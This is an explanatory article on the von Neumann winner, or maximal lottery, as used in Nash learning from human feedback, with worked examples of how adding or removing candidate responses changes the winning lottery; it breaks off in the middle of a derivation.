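# Which added or removed responses can move the von Neumann winner

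## Responses, pairwise votes and the von Neumann winner

The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over options, used to choose among them when people disagree about which is best. It is determined by votes that compare the options two at a time. An option drawn from this distribution gets, on average, at least as many votes as any fixed rival it is compared with. Voting theorists call the distribution the maximal lottery. Since 2023 it has also been a target for training language models, under the name Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

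Voting theory applies to training language models because the people who judge the models' answers disagree. Developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit one numerical score to all these judgments and train the model to write answers that score well. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed dropping the score and training the model directly towards answers that people prefer, on average, to those of any competing model.

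Developers cannot compare all possible answers to a prompt, so they work with a limited set, usually sampled from a model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the make-up of such a set depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want. A second sample would contain different answers, so it matters whether adding or removing a response changes the winner. Sometimes it does and sometimes it provably cannot, and distinguishing these cases requires an exact definition of the winner.

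### Margins and lotteries

A response is one possible answer to a fixed prompt. It corresponds to an alternative in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The candidate set is the finite set of responses to that prompt that voters choose from. The margin of A over B is the number of voters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. The margin of B over A is therefore the same number with the opposite sign, and the margin of any response over itself is zero.

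Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example small enough to work by hand. One hundred delegates must divide a national budget, and they have four proposals before them. Read the proposals as four responses to a prompt and the delegates as voters, with these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
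| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

The groups of 25 and 45 put A above B, which makes 70 voters, and the other 30 put B above A. The margin of A over B is 40. The same count for every pair gives the margin matrix, in which each entry is the margin of the row's response over the column's:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
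| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

A response that beats every other response in a pairwise vote is a Condorcet winner. This electorate has none, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to both A and C. Each voter ranks the responses consistently, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up.

A single score per response cannot represent a cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. According to a theorem set out by Halpern and colleagues, the usual method of fitting these scores (the Bradley–Terry model) ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores. If all four responses here are equally likely to be drawn, A ranks first because its margins add up to 110, against 80 for C, even though 55 of the 100 voters prefer C to A.

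Lotteries offer a solution. A lottery is a probability distribution over the candidate set. A language model's policy, its rule for answering, is a lottery because it gives each response some probability of appearing for a given prompt. The expected margin of a lottery against a response is the average of the margins of the lottery's responses against that response, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if A beats B by 40 and C loses to B by 10, a lottery that picks A or C with equal probability has an expected margin of 15 against B. The expected margin against another lottery is the average over the draws from both.

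A von Neumann winner is a lottery whose expected margin against every candidate response is zero or more. Its expected margin against any other lottery is then also zero or more, because that margin is a weighted average of its expected margins against single responses. The support of a lottery is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. These responses are in use, and the rest are unused. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner is the lottery that gives it probability 1, because any other lottery has a negative expected margin against it.

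### Why a winner always exists

In every electorate, at least one lottery loses to nothing. The proof comes from game theory. Two players each name a response in secret. The voters then compare the two responses, and the player with the less popular one pays the other the margin. The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, since both have the same options and follow the same rules. Rock-paper-scissors is the special case of three responses in a cycle with equal margins. A player may randomize, which amounts to playing a lottery.

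A cautious player looks for the lottery with the best worst case:

maximize over p the minimum over q of the expected margin of p against q.

John von Neumann proved in 1928, in his minimax theorem, that in every finite zero-sum game this best worst case equals the smallest amount, v, to which the opponent can hold the player. Because the game is symmetric, v is also the most the opponent can guarantee. The player loses whatever the opponent gains, so the smallest amount to which the opponent can hold the player is also −v. Therefore v = −v, so v is zero. The LessWrong post *nash equilibria of symmetric zero sum games* argues more informally that a player who expected to lose at equilibrium could copy the opponent's lottery and break even.

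The cautious player's lottery therefore has a worst case of zero, which makes it a von Neumann winner by definition. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) state in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that the von Neumann winners are exactly the lotteries with the best worst case in this game, so every margin matrix has at least one. If both players use such a lottery, neither can gain by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the "Nash" in NLHF refers to it.

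### Solving the example

One can find a von Neumann winner by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, using fast standard software. The unknowns are the lottery's probabilities and its worst-case expected margin v. One maximizes v, subject to the expected margin against each response being at least v and the probabilities being non-negative and adding up to 1. Because the maximum v is known to be zero, one can instead set v to zero and look for any lottery that meets the constraints.

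With four responses this is pencil work. Write a, b, c and d for the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Each column of the margin matrix gives one constraint:

- against A: −40b + 10c − 80d ≥ 0
- against B: 40a − 10c + 10d ≥ 0
- against C: −10a + 10b − 80d ≥ 0
- against D: 80a − 10b + 80c ≥ 0

The constraint against A says that c is at least 4b + 8d. The constraint against C says that b is at least a + 8d. Together they make c at least 4a + 40d. But the constraint against B says that c is at most 4a + d. Both can hold only if d is zero, and then c ≥ 4b ≥ 4a ≥ c, so all of these are equal. Hence a = b and c = 4a, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the winner is

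1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C.

This is the lottery that Brandl and Brandt report. Its expected margin is zero against A, B and C, and 65 against D, so the constraint against D holds strictly. The steps also show that no other lottery satisfies the constraints. D gets zero probability even though it beats B, and Brandl and Brandt note that withdrawing D would not change the winner.

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by 40, so C gets 40 parts. A and B get 10 parts each, from the margins of B over C and of C over A. C therefore gets the largest share, although it beats A by only 10 and loses to B, and that share depends on a vote between A and B. Because B loses heavily to A and C beats A only narrowly, the lottery needs four parts of C for each part of B to tie with A.

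### When there is more than one winner

The simplest tie has two responses and an evenly split electorate. The margin is zero, so every lottery over the two responses is a von Neumann winner. The same is true for any number of responses if each voter can be paired with another who has the exact reverse ranking, because every margin is then zero. Any mixture of two winners is also a winner, so there is either one von Neumann winner or infinitely many.

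Ties of this kind cannot occur if the number of voters is odd and every voter has a strict ranking, meaning they are never indifferent between two responses. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, proved that the equilibrium is unique if every payoff off the diagonal is an odd integer. If k out of n voters prefer one response to another, the margin is k − (n − k) = 2k − n, which is odd whenever n is. The budget example has 100 voters and even margins, so the theorem does not cover it, but the calculation above shows that its equilibrium is unique.

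With an even number of voters, there is still usually a single winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes an electorate by the share of voters who hold each ranking, and shows that the electorates with several winners form a negligible set. An arbitrarily small change in the shares can leave just one winner.

Near a tie, however, a small change in the votes can change the von Neumann winner a lot. With two responses, a response that 51 percent of people prefer gets probability 1, and at 49 percent it gets probability 0. Munos and colleagues cite as an advantage of their method that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the mix of people changes. This is true in their example, where three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle over three responses. When the groups are equal in size, each response gets probability 1/3. If one group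 falls short of a third of the population by a small amount ε, two of the probabilities rise by ε/2 and the other falls by ε. The RLHF solution instead puts all the probability on one response and jumps to a different one when ε changes sign. The smooth change depends on the cycle, since the von Neumann winner also jumps when there are only two responses.

### One target under several names

Germain Kreweras described these lotteries in 1965. Fishburn independently arrived at them in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984) and studied them in more detail, as a way to use the ballots to construct a lottery "socially as preferred as every other lottery". According to Brandl and colleagues, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered them since.

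The name "von Neumann winner" comes from Dudík and colleagues, whose work was motivated by web search. A search engine can show a user a blend of two rankings and learn from the clicks which one the user prefers, but it gets no absolute grade for either. Earlier work on learning from such comparisons had mostly assumed that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues thought this assumption unrealistic, particularly for large sets of options, and replaced the Condorcet winner with a randomized choice that always exists. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace NLHF to that proposal and use "von Neumann winner" for the equilibrium that NLHF seeks.

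Munos and colleagues work with preference probabilities instead of margins. They write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and look for the policy with the best worst-case probability of winning against any other policy. The change of units makes no difference to the winner. With n voters and half a vote to each side for every indifferent one,

P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + margin of y over y′ / 2n.

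In the example, A's margin of 40 over B becomes a probability of 1/2 + 40/200, or 70 percent, which is the share of voters who prefer A. The formula still holds when margins and probabilities are averaged over draws from two lotteries. A larger expected margin therefore always means a larger probability of winning, and the same lottery has the best worst case in either unit. Only the value of the game changes, from 0 to 1/2. The von Neumann winner, 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C, wins 50 percent of the time against A, B or C and 82.5 percent of the time against D.

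In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove the general statement for a language model, with all texts up to some maximum length as the candidates. According to Halpern and colleagues, NLHF and the maximal lottery coincide when there is one prompt, finitely many candidates and no regularization (the penalty that developers usually add to keep the trained model near the one it started from). Analyzing one prompt at a time gives the same result if the policy can answer each prompt independently, because the best worst case over many prompts is then the best worst case at each.

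The equivalence depends on keeping the sizes of the majorities. Kreweras considered only who wins each vote, so a win by 2 votes counted as much as a win by 80. In the example, that rule gives A, B and C a third each. This matters somewhat in practice, because Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent training pipelines for reward models reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. A developer who trained towards the NLHF equilibrium on such labels would be aiming at the equal split.

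## Removing responses that have zero probability

In the budget example, the von Neumann winner gives proposal D probability zero, and withdrawing D does not change the winner. The same holds in every electorate. Suppose a lottery p is a von Neumann winner on some candidate set, and one or more responses with probability zero under p are removed. Then p is still a lottery over the remaining responses, and its expected margin against each of them is still zero or more because those margins have not changed. So p is a von Neumann winner on the smaller set.

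D appears in the linear program as the unknown d and as a constraint. Deleting both leaves c ≥ 4b, b ≥ a and 4a ≥ c, which have the same solution as before.

Removing a response that has zero probability can change which response RLHF favours. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* has an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. RLHF favours the response with the most wins over all pairs and voters, which is red, with 7 wins against 6 for blue and 2 for green. If green is removed, blue has 3 wins and red has 2, so RLHF switches to blue, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The von Neumann winner is blue in both cases, because three of the five people prefer blue to each of the other colours.

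Choice theorists call the property that the von Neumann winner has here contraction consistency: what is chosen from a set is still chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Brandl and Brandt write it as

S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(X ∩ Y).

Here X contains all lotteries over the larger candidate set, Y contains all lotteries over the smaller one, and S selects the von Neumann winners. The property holds for whole lotteries but not for single responses. For example, B has positive probability alongside A and C, but if C is removed, B loses to A by 70 votes to 30 and its probability falls to zero. The guarantee also assumes that no responses are added later, since a new response can make a discarded one matter again.

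### Finding unused responses without solving for the winner

Some unused responses are visible in the margin table. In the budget example, A does better than D against every response, including D itself.

No von Neumann winner can give positive probability to a response like D. Suppose a lottery p did, and let p′ be the same lottery with D's probability moved to A. The expected margin of p′ over p is D's old probability times the amount by which A does better than D against p. That amount is positive because A does at least as well as D against every response and beats D outright. So p′ beats p, and p was not a winner. The argument uses only those two facts about A and D, so it covers any response that every voter ranks below some other one, a case that Brandl and colleagues credit to Fishburn.

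A developer can delete such responses, check the smaller table for more, and repeat. The test does not find every response that has zero probability, because a response can lose to the winning lottery even when no single response does better than it against every response in the table.

### Why a unique winner stays unique

If the old winner was unique, it is still the only winner after responses with zero probability are removed. The removal proof shows only that it is still a winner, since each removed response takes away a constraint that might have ruled out other lotteries. It stays unique because a unique winner beats every unused response by a positive expected margin, as it beats D by 65. This is an instance of strict complementarity.

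The proof uses the fact that, for any response x, either some von Neumann winner beats x or some von Neumann winner uses x. To show this, suppose no winner beats x. Let w be any list of non-negative weights on the responses, not necessarily adding up to 1, and let m(w, y) be the weighted sum of margins against y. Suppose m(w, y) ≥ 0 for every y. If the weights are all zero, then m(w, x) = 0. Otherwise, scaling them to add up to 1 gives a winner, which by assumption doesn't beat x, so m(w, x) ≤ 0.

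The inequality m(w, x) ≤ 0 therefore follows from the inequalities m(w, y) ≥ 0 and w(y) ≥ 0, taken over all responses y. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, it must then be a sum of those inequalities with non-negative multipliers. In other words, there are numbers λ(y) ≥ 0 and μ(y) ≥ 0 such that, for every w,

−m(w, x) = Σ λ(y) m(w, y) + Σ μ(y) w(y).

Let q be the list of weights λ with 1 added to the weight of x. Moving the λ terms to the left turns the equation into

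margin of q over w = Σ μ(y) w(y).

The right-hand side is never negative, so q does not lose to any response. Dividing q by the sum of its entries gives a von Neumann winner that gives x positive probability. If there is only one winner and it gives x zero probability, this second case is impossible, so the winner beats x.

Let p be the only winner on the full set, and let q be any winner on a smaller set that still contains p's support. For small ε > 0, consider the mixture (1 − ε)p + εq. Neither p nor q has a negative margin against any remaining response, so the mixture doesn't either. Against each removed response, p has a strictly positive margin, so the mixture does too if ε is small enough. The mixture is therefore a winner on the full set. Since p is the only such winner, q must equal p.

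In the budget example, any ε up to 13/15 works, because p beats D by 65 and no lottery over A, B and C loses to D by more than 10. A second winner on A, B and C would therefore have produced a second winner on all four proposals.

When an odd number of voters submit strict rankings, every margin between two responses is odd, and deleting other responses doesn't change it. The von Neumann winner is therefore unique on every subset of responses, by a 1997 theorem of Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton. The longer proof is needed only for electorates with even margins.

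### What changes when there are ties

With several winners, all those that use only the remaining responses are still winners, but new ones can join them. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, use an electorate of six that shows how:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | X, Z, Y |
| 2 | Y, X, Z |
| 1 | Z, Y, X |

X ties with Y, X beats Z by 4, and Z beats Y by 2. A winner cannot use Z, because it would then lose to X. If X has probability a and Y has the rest, the margin against Z is 4a − 2(1 − a), which is zero or more when a is at least 1/3. The winners are therefore the mixtures of X and Y with at least a third on X. (If the two majorities were equal in size, X would need at least half.)

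None of these winners gives Z any probability. But removing Z leaves only the tie between X and Y, so every mixture of the two is then a winner, including Y alone, which lost to Z before.

The set of winners has grown, but the responses that appear in at least one winner are still X and Y. In general, if E is the set of such responses, removing responses outside E does not change E. By the result above, each response outside E is beaten by some winner. Averaging enough winners gives a single winner, p, that puts positive probability on every response in E and beats every response outside it. After the removal, p is still a winner. Any other winner q on the smaller set must tie with p, since neither can lose to the other. But p beats every remaining response outside E and loses to none inside it, so q can tie with p only if it puts no probability outside E.

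A program that computes the von Neumann winner usually returns one lottery, and it may return a different one after an unused response is removed. No tie-breaking rule can prevent this in every electorate. If a fourth response, W, beats X by 6 and loses to Y by 2, the winners among X, Y and W are the mixtures of X and Y that give X a probability of at most 1/4. A rule that always kept its pick when unused responses were removed would have to pick the same lottery from X, Y and Z as from X, Y and W, since removing Z or W leaves only X and Y. But its pick must give X a probability of at least 1/3 in the first set and at most 1/4 in the second.

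Electorates with these margins exist. Two voters can both rank one response immediately above another and otherwise have opposite rankings. Such a pair adds 2 to the margin between those two responses and doesn't change any other margin, so enough pairs can produce any table of even margins.

### The support as a choice of responses

Some voting theorists study only which responses the von Neumann winner uses, not their probabilities. Much of this work concerns tournaments, in which every pairwise vote has a winner and the size of the majority does not count. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) credits Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton with introducing the bipartisan set in 1993. This set contains the responses that the von Neumann winner uses when every majority counts as 1, and in a tournament that winner is always unique. Dutta and Laslier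 (1999) studied the essential set, which takes the size of each majority into account and allows ties. It contains every response that at least one von Neumann winner uses, so it is the set E of the previous proof.

In the budget example both sets are A, B and C. They can differ because a single landslide counts for more in the essential set. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10, and D beats B by 80 but loses to A and C by 10 each. If every majority counts as 1, a lottery with equal chances of A, B and C beats D. If the margins are kept, the same lottery loses to D by 20 on average, so D gets positive probability.

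Both sets stay the same when responses outside them are removed. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) calls this the strong superset property and splits it into two requirements. An unchosen response must stay unchosen when other unchosen responses are removed, and choosing again from the chosen set must not shrink it. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that a rule has this property exactly when some preference relation between sets explains its choices, in the sense that no other available set is preferred to the chosen one.

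They also prove that no scoring rule has this property. Scoring rules give points for each position in a voter's ranking, and in the six-voter electorate every such rule chooses X alone. If Z, which was not chosen, is removed, X and Y tie and the rule chooses both. The essential set already contains both X and Y before Z is removed.

Copeland's rule chooses the responses with the most pairwise wins, and removing a response it rejects can change its choice. In the budget example, A and C each win two votes, while B and D win one each, so the rule chooses A and C. Without D, the remaining three have one win each, so the rule also chooses B.

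### What stability adds

Brandt and Harrenstein call a rule stable if it has the strong superset property and also meets a condition on unions: if it chooses the same set from two candidate sets, it chooses that set from the two combined. A choice can therefore be checked by adding one response at a time. Suppose a stable rule chooses all of a set when given only that set, and rejects each other response when that response alone is added. Then it chooses exactly that set from the whole pool.

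For unique von Neumann winners, the union condition follows from the earlier results. Suppose a developer splits a pool of responses into two overlapping batches, and the batches' unique winners have the same support. Each is also the only winner on that support alone, so they are the same lottery. This lottery loses to no response in either batch, so it is a winner on the whole pool. It also beats every response outside its support, so no winner on the whole pool can give any of those responses positive probability.

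The essential set can violate the union condition when there are ties, although Brandt and Harrenstein count it among the stable rules. The responses X, Y, Z and W from the tie-breaking argument are an example. The essential set is X and Y both for X, Y and Z and for X, Y and W. With all four responses, a mixture of X and Y would need at least a third on X to avoid losing to Z and at most a quarter on X to avoid losing to W, so every winner must put some probability on Z or W. The bipartisan set is always stable because tournaments exclude ties.

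It can be very hard to tell whether a rule is stable. Schwartz proposed the tournament equilibrium set in 1990, along with a conjecture that, if true, would have implied the rule is stable. In 2013 a group of mathematicians proved that counterexamples exist with about 10^136 responses, without constructing one. Brandt and colleagues then found one with 24 responses.

Their method starts from a single response x and reverses the result of every vote that involves it. A stable rule must choose x before the reversal, after it, or both times. Suppose the rule rejects x both times. Take two copies of the other responses, and arrange the votes between the copies so that each response has the same results against the other copy as x had either before or after the reversal. The rule then rejects any single response from the second copy when it is added to the first. By stability, the rule chooses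 only from the first copy when given both copies together. The same argument with the copies swapped shows that it chooses only from the second, which is a contradiction. In a computer search, Brandt and colleagues found a tournament of 13 responses in which the tournament equilibrium set leaves out one response both before and after the reversal. Two copies of the other 12 form the counterexample, which violates the union condition.

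The same reversal limits how few responses a stable rule can choose on average. The bipartisan set contains x exactly when x beats the von Neumann winner of the other responses, and in a tournament the two cannot tie. Reversing x's results turns a win into a loss and a loss into a win, so the bipartisan set contains x in exactly one of the two tournaments. Pairing all tournaments of a given size this way shows that the bipartisan set contains half of the responses on average. Every other stable rule chooses x in at least one tournament of each pair, so it chooses at least half on average. Brandt and colleagues conclude that no stable rule for tournaments chooses fewer responses on average than the bipartisan set at any size.

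This average treats every pattern of majorities as equally likely, but in real electorates they are not. Condorcet winners are common in practice, and when there is one, it is the only member of the bipartisan set. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 candidates, under several assumptions about how voters' preferences vary, in which the von Neumann winner gave positive probability to fewer than four candidates on average. With 30 candidates, an average of more than 26 could therefore be removed without changing the winner.

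## Adding a response, and removing one that is in use

Adding a response x gives the linear program one new unknown and one new constraint. The old winner, p, still meets the old constraints because the margins between the old responses have not changed. So p remains a von Neumann winner exactly when it meets the new constraint, which is that the expected margin of x against p is zero or less.

The test needs only the votes between the newcomer and the responses that p uses. In the budget example, p is 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C, so the expected margin of a fifth proposal against it is

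(margin over A + margin over B + 4 × margin over C) / 6.

The vote between the fifth proposal and D does not affect the result of the test. A proposal that beats A and B by 15 each and loses to C by 10 fails the test because 15 + 15 − 40 is negative, even though the proposal beats two of the three in use.

The same number measures what a developer gives up by ignoring the new response x. None of the old responses beats p on average, so if x does, no response or mixture in the larger set beats p by more than x does.

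### What has to change along with the winner

Suppose the old set and the new set each have a unique winner. If adding x changes the winner, the new winner gives x positive probability. If it gave x zero probability, then by contraction consistency it would also be a winner on the old set, which is the new set without x. But the only winner on the old set is p, so the winner would not have changed.

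An added response can therefore shift probability among the old responses only if it is in use itself. RLHF does not guarantee this. In the three-colour example, adding green to red and blue changes RLHF's choice from blue to red, even though green comes last.

If the expected margin of x against p is exactly zero, p is still a winner but no longer the only one, because a unique winner beats every response it does not use and p only ties with x.

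When x comes into use, at least one old response must also come into use or drop out of use. By a lemma in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016), a unique von Neumann winner always uses an odd number of responses. If only x joined the old support, that number would become even.

The lemma follows from linear algebra. A winner ties with every response it uses, because its expected margin against itself is zero and none of the terms in that average is negative. Its probabilities therefore solve a system of equations, one for each response in use, that set these expected margins to zero. A margin matrix always has even rank, so if the number of responses in use is even, the solutions form a space with an even number of dimensions. This space has at least one dimension, so it must have at least two. The probabilities can then change slightly while keeping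 all the ties and a total of 1. A unique winner beats the unused responses by positive margins, so a small enough change keeps those margins positive and produces a second winner, contradicting uniqueness.

### Several newcomers at once

Newcomers that fail the test one by one also fail together. If p has a non-negative expected margin against each of them, it meets every constraint in the enlarged program, and the votes between the newcomers themselves are irrelevant. Choice theorists call the general property expansion consistency: what is chosen from each of two sets is chosen from the two combined. Brandl and Brandt write it as

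S(X) ∩ S(Y) ⊆ S(conv(X ∪ Y)).

X and Y each contain all lotteries over one of two candidate sets, and conv(X ∪ Y) contains all mixtures of these, which are the lotteries over the combined set. In the budget example, if p also wins when another proposal replaces D, then p wins when all five proposals are available.

This can save a lot of voting. Suppose a developer has the winner for the four budget proposals and receives 500 more. Testing each new one against A, B and C takes 1,500 pairwise votes, while filling in the margin matrix for all 504 would take more than 126,000. If every new proposal fails the test, both procedures give the same winner.

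Contraction and expansion together imply that, when several responses are added, p wins on the enlarged set if and only if it wins with each newcomer added alone. Brandl and colleagues call this combined condition agenda-consistency. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to comparisons of AI agents, lists it among the properties that maximal lotteries guarantee. Brandl and Brandt prove that a rule for choosing lotteries satisfies both conditions exactly when it always picks the best available lotteries under some fixed preference relation that is continuous and convex. Continuous means that small changes to two lotteries do not overturn a strict preference between them, and convex means that mixing lotteries preserves preferences. The relation may contain cycles, as it does here.

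The guarantee holds only if a single lottery remains a winner after every addition. In the earlier example, every mixture of X and Y loses to Z or to W. The guarantee also requires that none of the added responses beat p. If one does, p is no longer the winner, and another added response that lost to p may do well against the new winner.

### A newcomer that takes part of the probability

Suppose the delegates in the budget example receive a fifth proposal, E. They keep their rankings of the other four, and 60 of them place E just above C. The group of 45 that ranks C first splits three ways over E:

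| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, E, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, E, C, D |
| 15 | E, C, A, D, B |
| 25 | C, E, A, D, B |
| 5 | C, A, D, B, E |
| 10 | D, B, C, A, E |

E loses to A and B by 20 each, beats C by 20 and beats D by 70. Its expected margin against the old winner is (−20 − 20 + 80)/6, or 20/3, so it passes the test. If the delegates kept the old lottery, E would beat it 53.3 percent of the time.

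The new winner is

0.4 A + 0.4 C + 0.2 E.

C beats A, A beats E and E beats C, so the probabilities again follow from the margins in this cycle. A gets 20 parts from the margin between C and E, C gets 20 from the margin between A and E, and E gets 10 from the margin between A and C. The lottery therefore ties with A, C and E. It beats B by 8 and D by 78, so it is the only von Neumann winner.

B's probability falls from 1/6 to zero because E can replace it in the cycle. B was in the old lottery because it beats C, but E beats C by 20 rather than 10, and loses to A by 20 rather than 40. C's probability falls from 2/3 to 0.4.

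A's probability rises from 1/6 to 0.4 even though it has one more competitor. This violates the regularity condition. In the old cycle, A's share came from the narrow vote between B and C and was 10 parts of 60. In the new cycle, it comes from the vote between C and E and is 20 parts of 50.

Adding E changes the winner only if E's majority over C is large enough. Let k be that margin and keep the other votes as they are. E's expected margin against the old winner is (4k − 40)/6, which is negative when k is below 10, so the winner stays the same. When k is above 10, the new winner gives A, C and E shares in the ratio k : 20 : 10, and B gets nothing. At k = 12, for example, E's share is 24 percent.

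E does not enter gradually, because two lotteries tie at the threshold. When k is exactly 10, the old winner and the lottery 1/4 A + 1/2 C + 1/4 E both win, and so does every mixture of the two. A slightly larger k rules out all of them except the one with the most E. As E's majority over C grows further, E's share falls to 20 percent at k = 20 and 17 percent at k = 30, and A gains the probability that E loses.

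### Displacing every response in use

The simplest way for an added response to get all the probability is to beat every old response. It is then a Condorcet winner, and no other response can be in use.

If the old set has a Condorcet winner, whether an added response changes the von Neumann winner depends only on the vote between that response and the Condorcet winner. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed the von Neumann winner for language models instead of responses, using votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare the answers of two models. The winner gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new model would change the winner if it won the overall vote against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would have no effect if it lost that vote, however well it did against the other models.

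It would not necessarily take everything, however. A newcomer can remove the whole old support and still get only a minority of the probability, if it brings unused responses back into play. Take three responses c, d and e, written in lower case to keep them apart from the budget proposals. Suppose c beats d and e by 10 each, and d beats e by 30. Then c is a Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. Now a response x arrives that beats c by 50 and d by 30 but loses to e by 30:

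| | c | d | e | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 10 | 10 | −50 |
| d | −10 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| e | −10 | −30 | 0 | 30 |
| x | 50 | 30 | −30 | 0 |

The new winner gives x, d and e a probability of one third each. These three form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery ties with all of them. Its expected margin against c is (50 − 10 − 10)/3, or 10, so c no longer gets any probability.

So c, which beat every other response before x was added, now has zero probability, while d and e, which both lose to c, together have two thirds. Adding x makes c a bad choice, e is useful because it beats x, and d is useful because it beats e.

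### Pruning before the newcomer arrives

A developer who had computed the winner among c, d and e might have deleted d and e, since removing unused responses does not change the winner. The deletion test that compares rows of the margin matrix would also have led to their removal, because in the first three columns c does better than e against every response, and once e is gone, c does better than d as well.

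But when x is added, only c is left to compare it with. x beats c and gets probability 1, which is wrong for the full set because x loses to e by 30. Pruning unused responses is therefore safe only while the candidate set stays fixed. It is riskier in training methods that search for new responses that beat the current winner.

If every voter ranks one response above another, the lower one can be removed permanently, because it will never be in use as long as the higher one remains a candidate. When a new response is added, every voter who ranks the lower response above the new one also ranks the higher response above the new one. The higher response therefore does at least as well against the new one, and the row comparison that ruled out the lower response still holds. Comparing margins alone doesn't guarantee this, because margins against the present candidates don't limit results against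 future ones.

Unanimity is a strict requirement. Voters might all prefer another answer to one that is garbled or in the wrong language, but among serious answers a few voters are likely to disagree. In the budget example, D has zero probability, yet 10 delegates rank it first, so no other proposal beats it unanimously. A cautious developer can keep the unused responses and their votes on file, and return them to the linear program only when a new response passes the test.

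### Newcomers with a tiny edge

A newcomer can displace the old winner entirely even if it beats the old winner by only a few votes. Suppose the cycle of x, d and e keeps its margins of 30, but the margins involving c are smaller. Of 10,000 voters, 5,003 prefer x to c and 4,997 prefer c to x, so x wins by 6 votes, while c beats d and e by 2 votes each. Choosing x, d and e with probability 1/3 each then gives an expected margin of 2/3 of a vote against c. Because this margin is positive, c still loses all its probability.

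However, no response or lottery beats c by more than 6 votes in 10,000. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) measures a policy by its duality gap, which is the highest probability with which any rival beats it minus the lowest probability with which it beats any rival. A von Neumann winner has a gap of zero and c has a gap of 0.0006, so by this measure c is almost as good as the new winner, although the two have no response in common. A developer who wants only a good win rate can leave c in place, but one who treats the winner's probabilities as a summary of what people want would get a completely different summary from the new winner.

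A tiny margin may also be due to chance in who voted. If the 10,000 voters are a random sample from an evenly split population, the margin between two responses has a standard deviation of 100 votes, so a margin of 6 is almost no evidence of which response the population prefers.

The mix of voters can have the same effect. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users and three models. In both groups, 80 percent prefer model 1 to model 2, and 80 percent prefer model 2 to model 3. But 80 percent of the English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while 80 percent of the Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1.

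A difference of two percentage points in the share of English speakers can determine whether adding model 3 changes the von Neumann winner. Before model 3 is added, model 1 wins alone. If English speakers make up 51 percent of users, model 3 narrowly loses to model 1 and the winner stays the same. If they make up 49 percent, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the winner becomes 49.5 percent model 1, 1 percent model 2 and 49.5 percent model 3.

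Khalaf and colleagues instead propose a robust lottery, which has the best worst case over a range of plausible electorates. On LMArena, the difference between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on held-out votes was about 6 percent for the ordinary maximal lottery and about 2 percent for the most cautious robust version. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, where the policy maximizes its worst-case win rate against an adversary that can alter the preferences by a limited amount.

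The simple test for newcomers doesn't work for such methods. Suppose everyone in one group prefers y to z, everyone in another prefers z to y, and the lottery must do as well as possible in whichever group is worse for it. With only y and z available, the best lottery chooses them with equal chances and wins 25 percent of the time against y in the first group and against z in the second. Now add a newcomer that loses to both y and z by 55 to 45 in both groups. Always choosing the newcomer guarantees 45 percent, and putting any probability on y or z lowers that guarantee. The best lottery therefore always chooses the newcomer, even though it loses to both old responses in both groups.

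This cannot happen with the von Neumann winner. The old winner already guarantees an expected margin of zero, which is the best possible, so a new response can change the outcome only by beating the old winner. A robust lottery's guarantee is usually below zero, so a new response can also enter by raising that guarantee. Whether that is a drawback depends on the purpose, because in this example the new response is a compromise that neither group dislikes much.

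### How much probability the newcomer must get

The old winner also puts a lower limit on the newcomer's share. Write M(p, q) for the expected margin of p over q. Let p be the old winner and s the probability of x under the new winner. Let r be the new winner conditioned on the old responses, which means leaving out x and scaling up the other probabilities until they add up to 1. (If s is 1, there is nothing left to scale and no need for a bound.) The new winner cannot lose to p, so

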